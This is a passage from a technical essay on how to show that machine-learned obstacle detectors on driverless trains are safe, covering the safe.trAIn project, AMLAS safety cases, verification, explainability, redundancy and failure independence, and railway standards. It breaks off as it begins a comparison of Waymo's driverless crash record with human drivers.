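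Trains could feasibly run for long enough to test the 1% target. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, 299 encounters take 299,000 hours, which trains in the European region described earlier would complete in a little over nine months. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* states that needing so many samples makes black-box testing impossible. That seems too strong for a target of 1%, although it is fair for the strict hourly targets.

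The remaining objection concerns the sample and how long it stays valid. Someone has to find the encounters in 299,000 hours of video without relying on the detector under test, because its log omits the obstacles it missed. Drivers' reports would help, but they leave out obstacles the driver also missed. The result would apply only to that region, with its mix of obstacles, and only while the detector, the cameras and the surroundings stay much the same.

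It would also be an average over all encounters, which can hide poor detection in rare cases. If one encounter in 100 involves a person lying on the track, the 299 encounters include about three such people, and a detector that misses half of all such people has a one in eight chance of finding all three.

Replaying the recordings through each retrained version avoids waiting another nine months. This works as long as nobody uses them for training or for choosing between versions. A railway would need to keep them away from the developers, perhaps by having an independent assessor hold them, and add new recordings as the line changes.

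## What evidence is offered besides testing?

A railway that cannot collect enough representative encounters can add other kinds of evidence to its tests. The German safe.trAIn project, which set the 1% target, tried to work out what that evidence should be. Siemens and 15 partners, including three inspection companies, worked on it from January 2022 to March 2025. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, explains that the partners wanted to use technology somewhere between a laboratory set-up and a prototype to show how to build a safety case, rather than produce a complete one.

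Zeller's keynote describes five "pillars" of the strategy:

| Pillar | What the developer does | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored processes | Adapts development steps to learned functions, then documents and reviews them | Has the team overlooked a known problem? |
| Unconventional redundancy | Combines different sensors, and learned detectors with rule-based ones | Will one component's mistake cause a miss? |
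| Understanding of causes | Has rail and perception experts examine why components give their answers | Is the detector right for the wrong reason? |
| Real and simulated tests | Runs the detector through recorded, simulated and staged scenes | How often does it fail? |
| Monitoring in operation | Watches for unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions | Does the evidence still apply in service? |

Zeller expects the pillars to make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, monitoring has to be stricter than for a conventional system because the detector's behaviour is less certain.

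### From a concern to a checkable requirement

To organise the evidence, the partners listed 22 "AI safety concerns", which are known ways in which a learned function can go wrong. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe how a team deals with each one. Wrong labels in the training data for the track detector can serve as an example, with invented details:

1. The team narrows the concern to a goal for this train, such as "annotators mark the rails correctly at long range".
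2. It turns the goal into a requirement with a threshold, such as "a second annotator agrees on 99% of track pixels beyond 300 m".
3. It chooses a method of measuring or reducing the problem and assigns it to a stage of development.
4. It files the result as evidence in the safety case.

The threshold is the weak point, because nobody can calculate how many more people the train would hit if the annotators agreed on 98% of pixels instead of 99%. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that a concern's effect on the whole system may be impossible to determine, so they leave the threshold to the judgement of rail, safety and AI specialists.

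They report the following results for the 22 concerns:

| Concerns | Number | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data, wrong labels, unrepresentative data, poor separation of training and test data | 4 | Measurements on the datasets |
| Over- or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | 3 | Training curves, explanation methods, robustness tests |
| Poor planning of performance requirements, documentation, data sources, understanding of the data, or model design | 5 | Reviews and documents |
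| Inadequate domain specification, transparency, integration, hardware or operational data | 5 | Defined processes, a user manual, tests on the target hardware and on the track |
| Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | 4 | Not demonstrated |
| Concept drift | 1 | Considered irrelevant |

Data drift means that the images in service gradually diverge from the training images, while concept drift means that the right answer itself changes. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss concept drift because humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for detecting people but less so for detecting objects they leave on the track. Electric scooters, for example, were rare when many of today's trains entered service.

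The four concerns without sufficient evidence are serious. One is corner cases, which are rare or extreme situations, such as a person lying under a blanket between the rails. To address it, the developers would have to identify the corner cases in the operational design domain, show that the detector handles them, and reliably recognise any situation missing from the training. The list of concerns may also be incomplete, and Zeller and Schnitzer advise other projects to extend it.

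### Evidence about the data

The quality of the training and test data is the easiest thing to check. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS, developed at the University of York, for building the safety case of a learned component. They illustrate it with a detector of stop signs for a self-driving car, and ask four things of its data:

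- Relevance: the images resemble what the car's own camera will see. The example uses images from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that do not exist on British roads.
- Accuracy: the labels are right. Trained annotators draw the boxes, and someone checks a random sample.
- Balance: there are enough examples of every kind of sign.
- Completeness: the images cover the conditions in which the car will drive.

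To ensure the data is complete, the method divides the domain into small cells. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need images for every combination that can occur.

Such a grid works well for exposing gaps. In the example, it shows that there are too few images of heavy rain. The developers fill this gap with synthetic images, although safe.trAIn could not show that problems with synthetic data were under control.

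Filling a cell is much weaker evidence than testing the detector under that cell's conditions. A single image per cell would satisfy the requirement as written, but showing that the detector misses at most 1% of the time in every cell would take 299 encounters per cell, or about 517,000 in total. The grid also contains only the conditions that someone thought to list, so it would not reveal that everyone in the training images wears an orange vest unless clothing was one of the factors.

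### Proofs of robustness

Formal verification addresses the kind of failure that *DeepXplore* found, where a slightly darker image made a network steer the wrong way. It uses a mathematical proof to cover every level of brightness up to a limit, whereas a tester can try only some of them.

One way to construct such a proof is to replace each pixel value with a range and calculate which outputs are possible. If the lowest possible score for "person" stays above the detection threshold, no change within the range can make the detector miss that person. However, the calculated ranges grow too wide. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The calculation gives a range from 0.2 to 0.8. If *x* and *y* always have the same value because they come from the same pixel, the true range is only 0.4 to 0.6. Over many layers, such overestimates can make the result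 useless. A more exact calculation has to track which neurons are active together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

Paterson and colleagues report that these techniques do not yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. They give no maximum size, and a neuron count alone would be of little use, because a proof for a tiny change in the input is much easier than one for a large change. The input is also large, since a single high-definition colour image has more than six million values.

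In the stop-sign example, the developers use a tool called DeepCert to examine how fog affects the detector. They describe fog by a number that increases with its density and look for the level at which the detector stops meeting its requirement. In an illustrative graph, this happens at 0.5. If the car will never encounter fog denser than that, the developers can claim that the detector is robust enough.

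The example's stated aim is a detector that spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. The proof alone cannot show this, because someone would also have to translate the level of 0.5 into metres of visibility and measure how well drivers see signs in the same fog.

The proof also applies only to versions of the images in the verification set. It shows that the network's answer does not change, which is good only if the original answer was right. A network that overlooks a person in a grey coat at every brightness would still count as stable. Paterson and colleagues add that mathematically convenient measures of change may not reflect meaningful differences between images. For example, a 2% change to every pixel is barely visible, but the same total change concentrated in one place could erase a distant person.

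Within these limits, a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests. Zeller and Schnitzer nevertheless list robustness tests rather than proofs as the evidence for a train's obstacle detector.

### Explaining the detector's answers

Explanation methods are meant to show whether a network relies on a sensible clue or a shortcut. Zeller concedes in the keynote that explaining the whole perception system, from camera to output, is not feasible, so the partners examined individual components.

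One method produces a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's output. The safe.trAIn partners computed these maps for the track detector, kept the strongest pixels and compared them with the track that annotators had marked. They scored the overlap by Intersection over Union, the measure described earlier for boxes. If the marked track has 1,000 pixels and the map highlights 800, of which 600 lie on the track, the score is 600/1,200, or 0.5.

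A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret. The ballast beside the rails is a reasonable clue, but a network that uses it scores worse than one that uses only the rails. The keynote presents the measure as a baseline for further work and a way to start a discussion. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, found that assessing such maps depends heavily on subjective interpretation.

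Another method, called TCAV, tests whether a network has learned a concept that people understand, such as "person on the rails". Researchers collect images with and without the concept and find the pattern in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. They then check how often strengthening that pattern raises the network's score for "obstacle".

In safe.trAIn, the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails" received identical scores. The keynote concludes that the network was relying on a context common to both. If that context was the rails, the network had learned a shortcut. But the scores would also be identical if vehicles and people mattered equally, so the scores alone do not show which explanation is correct. The keynote also notes that the method needs a lot of computing power, does not work with every network and has no clear rules for interpreting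 the scores. However, developers can use the results to improve the network by retraining it with images of a concept it lacks.

These methods are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A concept test for orange vests could reveal that a detector depends on them, but only if someone already suspected that it did. Fraunhofer IKS reports that the project's partners had very few measures of explainability when it began, which suggests that this kind of evidence was still immature.

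### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can run beside the detector and raise an alarm when the camera shows something unlike the training data. This technique, called out-of-distribution detection, is meant for objects that nobody thought to include in that data, such as a bicycle on the rails.

The safe.trAIn partners used a monitor called PROWL. It uses a large general-purpose image model to describe each part of an image as a list of numbers. PROWL stores typical descriptions of everything that belongs to the operational design domain, and needs no examples of unfamiliar objects. If part of a new image doesn't resemble any stored description, PROWL marks that part as unfamiliar. In the partners' demonstration, it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was among the known objects. It also flags known objects when their important features are hidden, as can happen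 when a person is in an unusual pose.

The monitor helps in the case of the trolley but causes a problem in the case of the signal box. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) want the system to deal with novel situations, for example by switching to a safe state, which for a train usually means stopping. If the monitor wrongly flagged one image in a million and the train stopped each time, a camera taking ten images a second would cause a needless stop about every 28 hours. Tagiew uses a limit of one in 10,000 hours. The keynote itself mentions that unfamiliar objects are difficult to tell from varied backgrounds.

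Unlike a saliency map, a monitor has a direct effect on the miss rate:

remaining miss rate = detector's miss rate × (1 − share of misses that the monitor catches in time)

A monitor that caught 80% of misses would reduce a miss rate of 5% to 1%. But developers would have to measure that 80% on the obstacles the detector will miss in service, including ones nobody has imagined. Testing with shopping trolleys gives only a rough indication. Zeller and Schnitzer say that safe.trAIn still lacked a reliable method of this kind.

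### Monitoring and re-approval

A detector will probably need updates during its life. According to Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, an update may follow when the monitors find an anomaly, the surroundings change, or a new law requires new tests. Railways traditionally update safety software at intervals of months or years because each new assessment takes so long.

One proposed process produces most of the evidence automatically. The train collects data in service, and the developers use it to retrain the network, which they test on its own, in a simulation and then on the real hardware. On the track, the new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it processes live images but cannot control the train, before it may operate the brakes in field tests. An independent assessor examines the updated safety case before the version enters service. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug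 (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a platform that the project built for the standardised evaluation of models.

Automation speeds up repeat tests, but it does not supply new encounters or replace reviews. An update can need new evidence even if it doesn't change the training. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer runs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's parameters less precisely, so the developers have to repeat the verification on that computer.

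Monitoring in service cannot easily reveal that the detector is missing more people, because with no driver on board, nobody records a miss that ends without an accident. It can reveal changes in the input, such as darker images or more frequent unfamiliar objects.

Experience sometimes changes the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly recognised cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Use in clinics revealed this hazard, which the designers had not identified, and the developers had to revise the original hazard analysis.

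### One branch of a safety case

A safety case connects these pieces of evidence to a claim. AMLAS draws it as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. One branch for the stop-sign detector runs as follows:

1. The detector meets its safety requirements in the stated environment. One requirement is to detect stop signs in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of them. This claim assumes that the hazard analysis has identified the right requirements.
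2. The trained network meets the same requirements in a form that developers can measure. Here this is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all the listed weather and light conditions. A separate claim states that this figure is a valid translation of the original requirements.
3. The network reaches 0.90 on images that played no part in its development. Further claims state that these images are sufficient, that an independent team collected them and that the test computer resembles the one in the car.
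4. The evidence consists of the test results, the DeepCert results for fog and a written justification of the choice of images.

The last two steps resemble ordinary testing. The main addition is the set of claims around the test, each of which an assessor can challenge. The translation in step 2 is obviously open to challenge because mean average precision combines misses, false alarms and position errors in one number, so a detector could compensate for more misses with fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developers to show that 0.90 satisfies each of the original requirements.

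The requirement in step 1 can also be challenged because it counts images, which can hide the fact that the detector never recognises some signs. For a train, the top claim would have to count encounters and include the distance at which the detector reports each obstacle.

A real safety case has many such branches. Zeller and Schnitzer mention a safety case that Borg and colleagues built with AMLAS for a system that brakes for pedestrians. The argument was huge even though it covered a very restricted domain, and Zeller and Schnitzer consider it unclear whether the argument was complete.

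### What the standards demand

Other industries have written down what a developer of a learned function must show. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for AI in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on "learning assurance", which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have worked on a joint aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

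| Document | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers a prescribed list of topics, by methods of the developer's choice | Published; first edition 2020 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument with evidence on the choice and design of the AI system, data, safety analysis and verification | Published December 2024 |
| EASA concept paper | Learning assurance for systems that assist or work with a human | Guidance; second issue March 2024 |
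| ED-324/ARP6983 | A development and approval process for aviation products that contain machine learning | Still a draft in 2024 |
| EN 50716 | For railways: machine learning "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4 | Published 2023 |

UL 4600 gives developers the most freedom, while EASA prescribes the learning process in more detail. But Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues noted in 2023 that an earlier version of EASA's paper did not explain how to fit that process into the development of the whole aircraft. ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest match for camera-based obstacle detection, but according to Zeller and Schnitzer it does not specify the safety requirements for an AI system. A developer who follows it would still have to decide how many missed obstacles are acceptable.

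Röhrig explains that a railway cannot simply adopt these documents, because the EASA guidance and the criteria for driver assistance in cars assume that a human remains involved, whereas the train's detector replaces the driver completely. A developer who uses machine learning despite EN 50716 needs a specific justification, and will also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements. Röhrig considers such a justification possible, for instance with measures adapted from ISO/PAS 8800. Because no ready-made set of measures exists, the developer would have to show for each application that the chosen measures are effective enough for the SIL in question.

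### What the assessors concluded

Two of the inspection companies in safe.trAIn have reported shortcomings in its results. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* states that the detector did not reach the required range of 600 m. Röhrig reports that it did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. He criticises the choice of thresholds, the saliency maps, and the size and representativeness of the tests, but says that limited resources and data may be to blame.

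Röhrig also found gaps in the redundancy pillar. The keynote shows an architecture with separate paths for different sensors and for learned and rule-based detectors. He writes that the partners considered such dissimilar paths but did not implement them, and that it was unclear whether combining the components improved the overall result.

Both companies point out that nobody examined the software tools. This matters more for a learned detector than for ordinary software, because the training program creates the detector's function. A fault in that program can end up in the network, where TÜV NORD considers it harder to discover.

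Both companies still consider the general approach promising if developers apply it more completely and thoroughly. They helped develop it, so their approval carries less weight than their criticism of the result. That criticism also concerns a research project that was never meant to finish its safety case.

The project's partners added a "section 2½" to the standard technical safety report to cover dangerous errors that tests have found but retraining cannot fix without side effects. An assessor would have to decide whether the train can run with them. Röhrig expects this kind of assessment to depend more on expert judgement and less on checking compliance with rules.

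### Does this evidence support an equivalence claim?

An equivalence claim compares how often the detector and the driver fail, but most of the evidence in this section does not provide a failure rate. A developer may have accurate labels, a proof of robustness and sensible saliency maps, and still not know whether the detector misses 1% of obstacles or 5%. Zeller asks "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" about measurements from machine learning on a slide in his keynote.

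Even the verification tests in AMLAS do not directly measure how often a detector fails in service. Paterson and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. This is a good way to find faults, but the mix of images differs from what the detector will encounter in service, as it does with RAIL-BENCH's hand-picked scenes.

Railways already accept this kind of evidence for conventional software. Reviews and coding rules count towards a SIL even though they do not produce a failure rate. That is a fair argument for accepting it for learned detectors too, but railways have decades of experience with conventional software developed in this way. Röhrig also argues that the usual methods of avoiding faults and demonstrating correct function are not sufficient for learned systems, because only targeted tests can reveal their new kinds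 of fault.

A stronger defence of this evidence is that it supports the assumptions behind a statistical test. A run of 299 encounters without a miss is weak evidence of safety if the labels are wrong, the sample is unrepresentative or the surroundings have changed. Data checks address the labels and part of the sampling problem, and monitoring can show when the surroundings change. Evidence used this way doesn't need to produce its own failure rate, but it cannot replace the test.

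Some researchers try to derive numbers from the argument. Gleirscher and colleagues use the internal structure of a network to estimate its remaining error. Dong and colleagues, cited by Paterson and colleagues, use fault trees to derive failure probabilities for learned components. AMLAS suggests that developers may add a written "confidence argument" explaining why their descriptions of the component, the system, its environment and its safety requirements are sufficient.

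Putting a number on confidence shows how much depends on the remaining doubt. Suppose an assessor has confidence *c* that the detector misses at most a share *p* of obstacles, and believes that it misses at most a share *w* even if that claim is wrong. The miss rate the assessor should expect is then at most

c × p + (1 − c) × w

| Confidence *c* | Claimed miss rate *p* | Worst case *w* | Expected miss rate, at most |
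|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 100% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 1.0% |

If there is 90% confidence that a detector has a 1% miss rate, most of the expected misses come from the 10% chance that it doesn't, even if the worst case is only a 20% miss rate. Evidence that rules out very bad detectors, such as a check that would find a large gap in the training data, is therefore valuable even if it cannot distinguish a miss rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

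The remaining difficulty is obtaining the confidence. Suppose the claim that a detector misses at most 0.1% of obstacles depends on ten supporting claims, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. The assessor can be about 60% sure that all ten are true if the doubts are independent, 50% sure if no two of the claims can be false together, and 95% sure if the claims are either all true or all false.

These differences greatly change how much testing is needed. In the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, the assessor uses this confidence as the starting point for a test of the 1% target. If the confidence is 95%, no test is needed. At 60%, the detector must pass about 282 encounters without a miss. At 50%, it must pass about 327, which is more than the 299 that a plain statistical test requires. An assessor who does not know how the doubts are related therefore cannot tell whether the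 argument saves any testing.

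## Can several imperfect detectors add up to a safe one?

When engineers can't show that a single detector is good enough, they often install several and rely on at least one to detect each obstacle. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 25, both will miss only one in 625, provided the second is as reliable on the obstacles the first missed as on the others.

### Six channels on a freight train

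Gleirscher and colleagues apply the idea to a driverless freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h and detects obstacles with cameras alone. Their design has three levels:

- A channel is a camera with software that decides whether an obstacle is present.
- A module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, so does the module. If they keep disagreeing, the module reports a fault.
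- The train has three modules and brakes as soon as they no longer all agree.

The train therefore fails to react only if all six channels miss the obstacle. With a miss rate of 4% per channel and two encounters a day, the calculation is:

one module: 0.04² = 0.0016

three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazard rate: 2/24 per hour × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single module would miss an obstacle about once in ten months of continuous running, at the rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour calculated earlier. The later report by Peleska and colleagues gives the same rate. Two modules would reach 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about twice the limit.

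The 4% figure is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues judged from published results that both kinds of channel still miss at least 2% of obstacles, and they would estimate each channel's miss rate with the coupon collector's test. They also modelled the sensing, perception, communication and voting step by step, and found that faults in the sensors and in the voter, which compares the results, hardly affected the outcome, partly because they require SIL 4 development for the software. Peleska and colleagues point out that extra modules do not make the voter more reliable, so a railway might have to duplicate the voter too.

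### What a few shared misses do to the result

The multiplication treats the misses as independent. Suppose instead that all three modules miss some of the same obstacles, and that these make up a share *s* of each module's misses. No vote can catch them, so the hazard rate becomes approximately

2/24 × 0.0016 × s + 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

| Share of a module's misses that all three have in common | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
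|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1/7 |
| 1 in 1,300 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times |

The system meets the limit only if fewer than about 1 in 1,300 of a module's misses are shared by all three modules. Even this figure assumes that the two channels inside each module fail independently. If some obstacles defeat all six channels, they must account for no more than about 1 in 33,000 of each channel's misses.

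If we don't know how the misses are related, we can only safely say that six channels together miss no more often than the best one, which misses 4% of the time. Assuming the misses are independent lowers that figure by a factor of about ten million.

Channels can fail together in many ways. At dusk, every camera on the train receives a darker image. Networks trained on the same labels learn the same mistakes, such as treating plants between the rails as track. If all the modules use the same digital map, an error in the map makes them all check the wrong track.

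Gleirscher and colleagues discuss bad weather as one such common-cause failure. They expect at least one channel to detect it, because fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, while snow or a sandstorm looks like random noise. The train would then stop. That is plausible for dense fog, but drizzle or a low sun may leave an image that looks normal but hides a person in a grey coat.

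### Do separately built systems fail separately?

The best-known test of this question used ordinary programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their output with that of a version they had checked thoroughly.

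The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than independence allows:

| Versions failing on the same test | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 127 tests | 1,255 tests |
| Three or more | Less than 1 test | 704 tests |

The expected numbers follow from the failure rates of the individual versions, assuming the versions fail independently. They were wrong by a factor of ten for two or more failures and more than 1,500 for three or more. This is a problem for a design that multiplies six miss rates, because the error grows with the number of channels.

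One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from California failed on every one of those tests. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together in about one test in three million. The failures often came from subtle misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

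Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs, and their programmers were students. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. But the original paper cites a report of shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe.

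Hand-written programs are only a rough guide to neural networks. Two networks could be less alike than two programs, because randomness in training gives them different parameters, or more alike, because they learn from the same images. In the American insurers' tests, reflective material seemed to cause misses by cars from two manufacturers, which is weak evidence that detectors can share misses.

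### Hard obstacles are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), at NASA, showed mathematically why separate development does not guarantee separate failures. Applied to obstacle detectors, their reasoning starts with *θ*, the probability that a detector picked at random from all those that developers might build misses a particular obstacle. *θ* is small for a lorry at noon and larger for a child at dusk. The probability that two such detectors both miss an obstacle is the average of *θ*², which equals

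(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result if the detectors fail independently. The second term is zero only if every obstacle is equally hard to detect, so in practice two detectors fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, even if their development teams never communicate.

In an invented example, each channel misses 1% of easy obstacles, which make up 90% of the total, and 31% of hard ones, which make up the other 10%. Each channel misses 4% overall, as in the freight train. Two channels both miss 0.97% of obstacles, instead of the 0.16% expected if their misses were independent. All six miss the same obstacle in about one case in 11,000, and the hazard rate rises to 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the limit.

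Extra channels still help in this example. But on a hard obstacle, each one reduces the risk by a factor of about three, not 25, so the train would need ten channels instead of six. Knight and Leveson likewise suggest that a system might reach its target by using more versions than a calculation that assumes independence would give.

### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues propose to check independence by comparing the pixels that each channel relies on. The test runs as follows:

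1. Both channels process the same test images in the same order.
2. For each image and channel, an explanation method picks out the pixels that were essential to the result.
3. A chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related.
4. If they are, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. If not, they treat the misses as independent and multiply the rates.

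Two detectors that rely on different pixels may still miss the same objects. One may recognise a stalled car by its wheels and the other by its windows, yet both may miss it at dusk, when wheels and windows fade together. Knight and Leveson based their analysis on outcomes alone, because why programs fail on the same input does not matter in operation.

The test could also reject a good pair of channels, because both should rely on pixels that show the obstacle. Suppose a car covers 1,000 of an image's million pixels and each channel relies on 300 of those, chosen at random. The two sets will share about 90 pixels, whereas two random sets of 300 from the whole image would usually share none. The test would therefore show a strong relationship even if the channels' misses were independent.

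Testers could more directly count how often the modules miss the same obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that all three modules share fewer than 1 in 1,300 misses, they would need to examine about 4,000 misses by one module without finding any that the other two shared. Since a module misses 0.16% of obstacles, that takes about 2.5 million encounters. Testing the whole train against the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes the same number, so measuring independence this way doesn't reduce the testing needed.

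Butler and Finelli drew the same conclusion for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

Redundancy is much easier to defend when the target is less demanding. Two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles meet safe.trAIn's target of 1% if the second misses no more than one in four of the obstacles that the first misses. The pair in the invented example narrowly meets this target, with a combined miss rate of 0.97%, although the two channels' misses are far from independent. Testers can also treat the pair as one detector and run the 299 encounters on it, without assuming anything about how the two channels' misses are related.

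### What the rail standard accepts

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but, as Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge, not against design faults, software faults or the flaws of an imperfectly trained network.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware failures from wear can be independent, but design faults in software are not necessarily so. If a capacitor wears out in one computer, the capacitor in the next computer usually still works. But three copies of the same network that receive the same images miss the same obstacles, so together they still miss 4%.

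Even hardware failures are not always independent. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Gleirscher and colleagues therefore want to use UL 4600 alongside the rail standards, because it lets a safety case account for the remaining flaws of learning. A developer could then present the six-channel calculation in that safety case, but an assessor would still need a reason to believe that the channels fail independently.

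### Different sensors and simple checkers

A more promising way to avoid shared misses is to combine detectors that find different obstacles hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods and finds that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. For two channels like those in the invented example, the effect depends on how their hard obstacles overlap:

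| Hard obstacles of the two channels | Both miss |
|---|---|
| The same tenth of all obstacles | 0.97% |
| Two unrelated tenths | 0.16% |
| Two tenths with no overlap | 0.07% |

The last result is better than independence. A camera and a lidar may come close to it in some conditions, since a lidar supplies its own light and works in the dark. But both have difficulty with small objects close to the ground, and with almost anything in heavy snow. Gleirscher and colleagues expect radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further. Any such gain would have to be measured separately, because a different sensor does not remove causes outside the sensor, such as a wrong map.

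Engineers could also put a simple checker beside the learned detector, such as a lidar with one written rule to brake for anything taller than 50 cm in the train's path. They could test the checker much as they test a level-crossing detector, and they would know in advance that it ignores low objects. The learned detector would then have to detect the obstacles that the checker does not cover.

Suppose the checker can handle 80% of obstacles and misses one in 10,000 of those. If the learned detector misses 4% of the remaining 20%, the two together miss no more than about 0.8% of all obstacles. This calculation does not assume independence, but it requires the learned detector's miss rate on exactly the obstacles the checker cannot handle, which are likely to be the low and distant ones. If the learned detector misses 10% of them, the total rises to about 2%.

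The main weakness of such a checker is its range. A checker that detects obstacles 100 m ahead could stop the commuter train from about 40 km/h, assuming emergency braking and a two-second reaction time. At 100 km/h, it would need to detect them 490 m ahead, where weak reflections and errors in the predicted path become a problem.

### Paying for safety with false stops

Stopping trains whenever two systems disagree is an established practice on railways. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish system in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. But each additional channel that can stop the train can also cause unnecessary stops.

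In the freight train design, a false alarm from any of the six channels breaks the agreement between the modules and triggers the brakes. If each channel just meets Tagiew's limit of 10⁻⁴ false stops per hour, the train as a whole can have six times that rate. At that rate, a fleet of 100 trains, each running 16 hours a day, would have about one needless emergency stop a day. To keep the whole train within the limit, each channel could raise only one false alarm in 60,000 hours.

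Independence between the channels makes this problem worse. The train stops once if all six channels mistake the same shadow for an obstacle, but six times if each channel mistakes a different shadow for one. The channels that are best at detecting obstacles the others miss may therefore cause the most needless stops.

Peleska and colleagues suggest a majority vote once the individual channels have improved. The train would brake only if at least two of the three channels reported an obstacle. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and raises 10⁻⁴ false alarms per hour, and that false alarms are independent and last about a second.

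| Arrangement | Hazard rate per hour, independent misses | Hazard rate per hour, 1% of a module's misses common to all | False stops per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules, either can stop the train | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules, any can stop the train | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules, majority vote | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Almost none |

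If misses are independent, a majority vote has a hazard rate nearly 2,000 times higher than letting any module stop the train, and it would meet the limit only if each module missed no more than about 2.5% of obstacles. But if the modules share 1% of their misses, the majority vote's hazard rate is only about 50% higher, and it avoids almost all the false stops. The third module then adds very little protection against misses in either arrangement, because most of the danger comes from obstacles that all three modules miss.

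## What does experience in service show?

Railways have no service record to check such calculations against, but roads do. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles in American cities, so analysts can compare their crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one company, Waymo. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

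### Waymo's record

In an early comparison, after Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. (Later papers cite the study's result as 80%.) In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Both studies were peer-reviewed.

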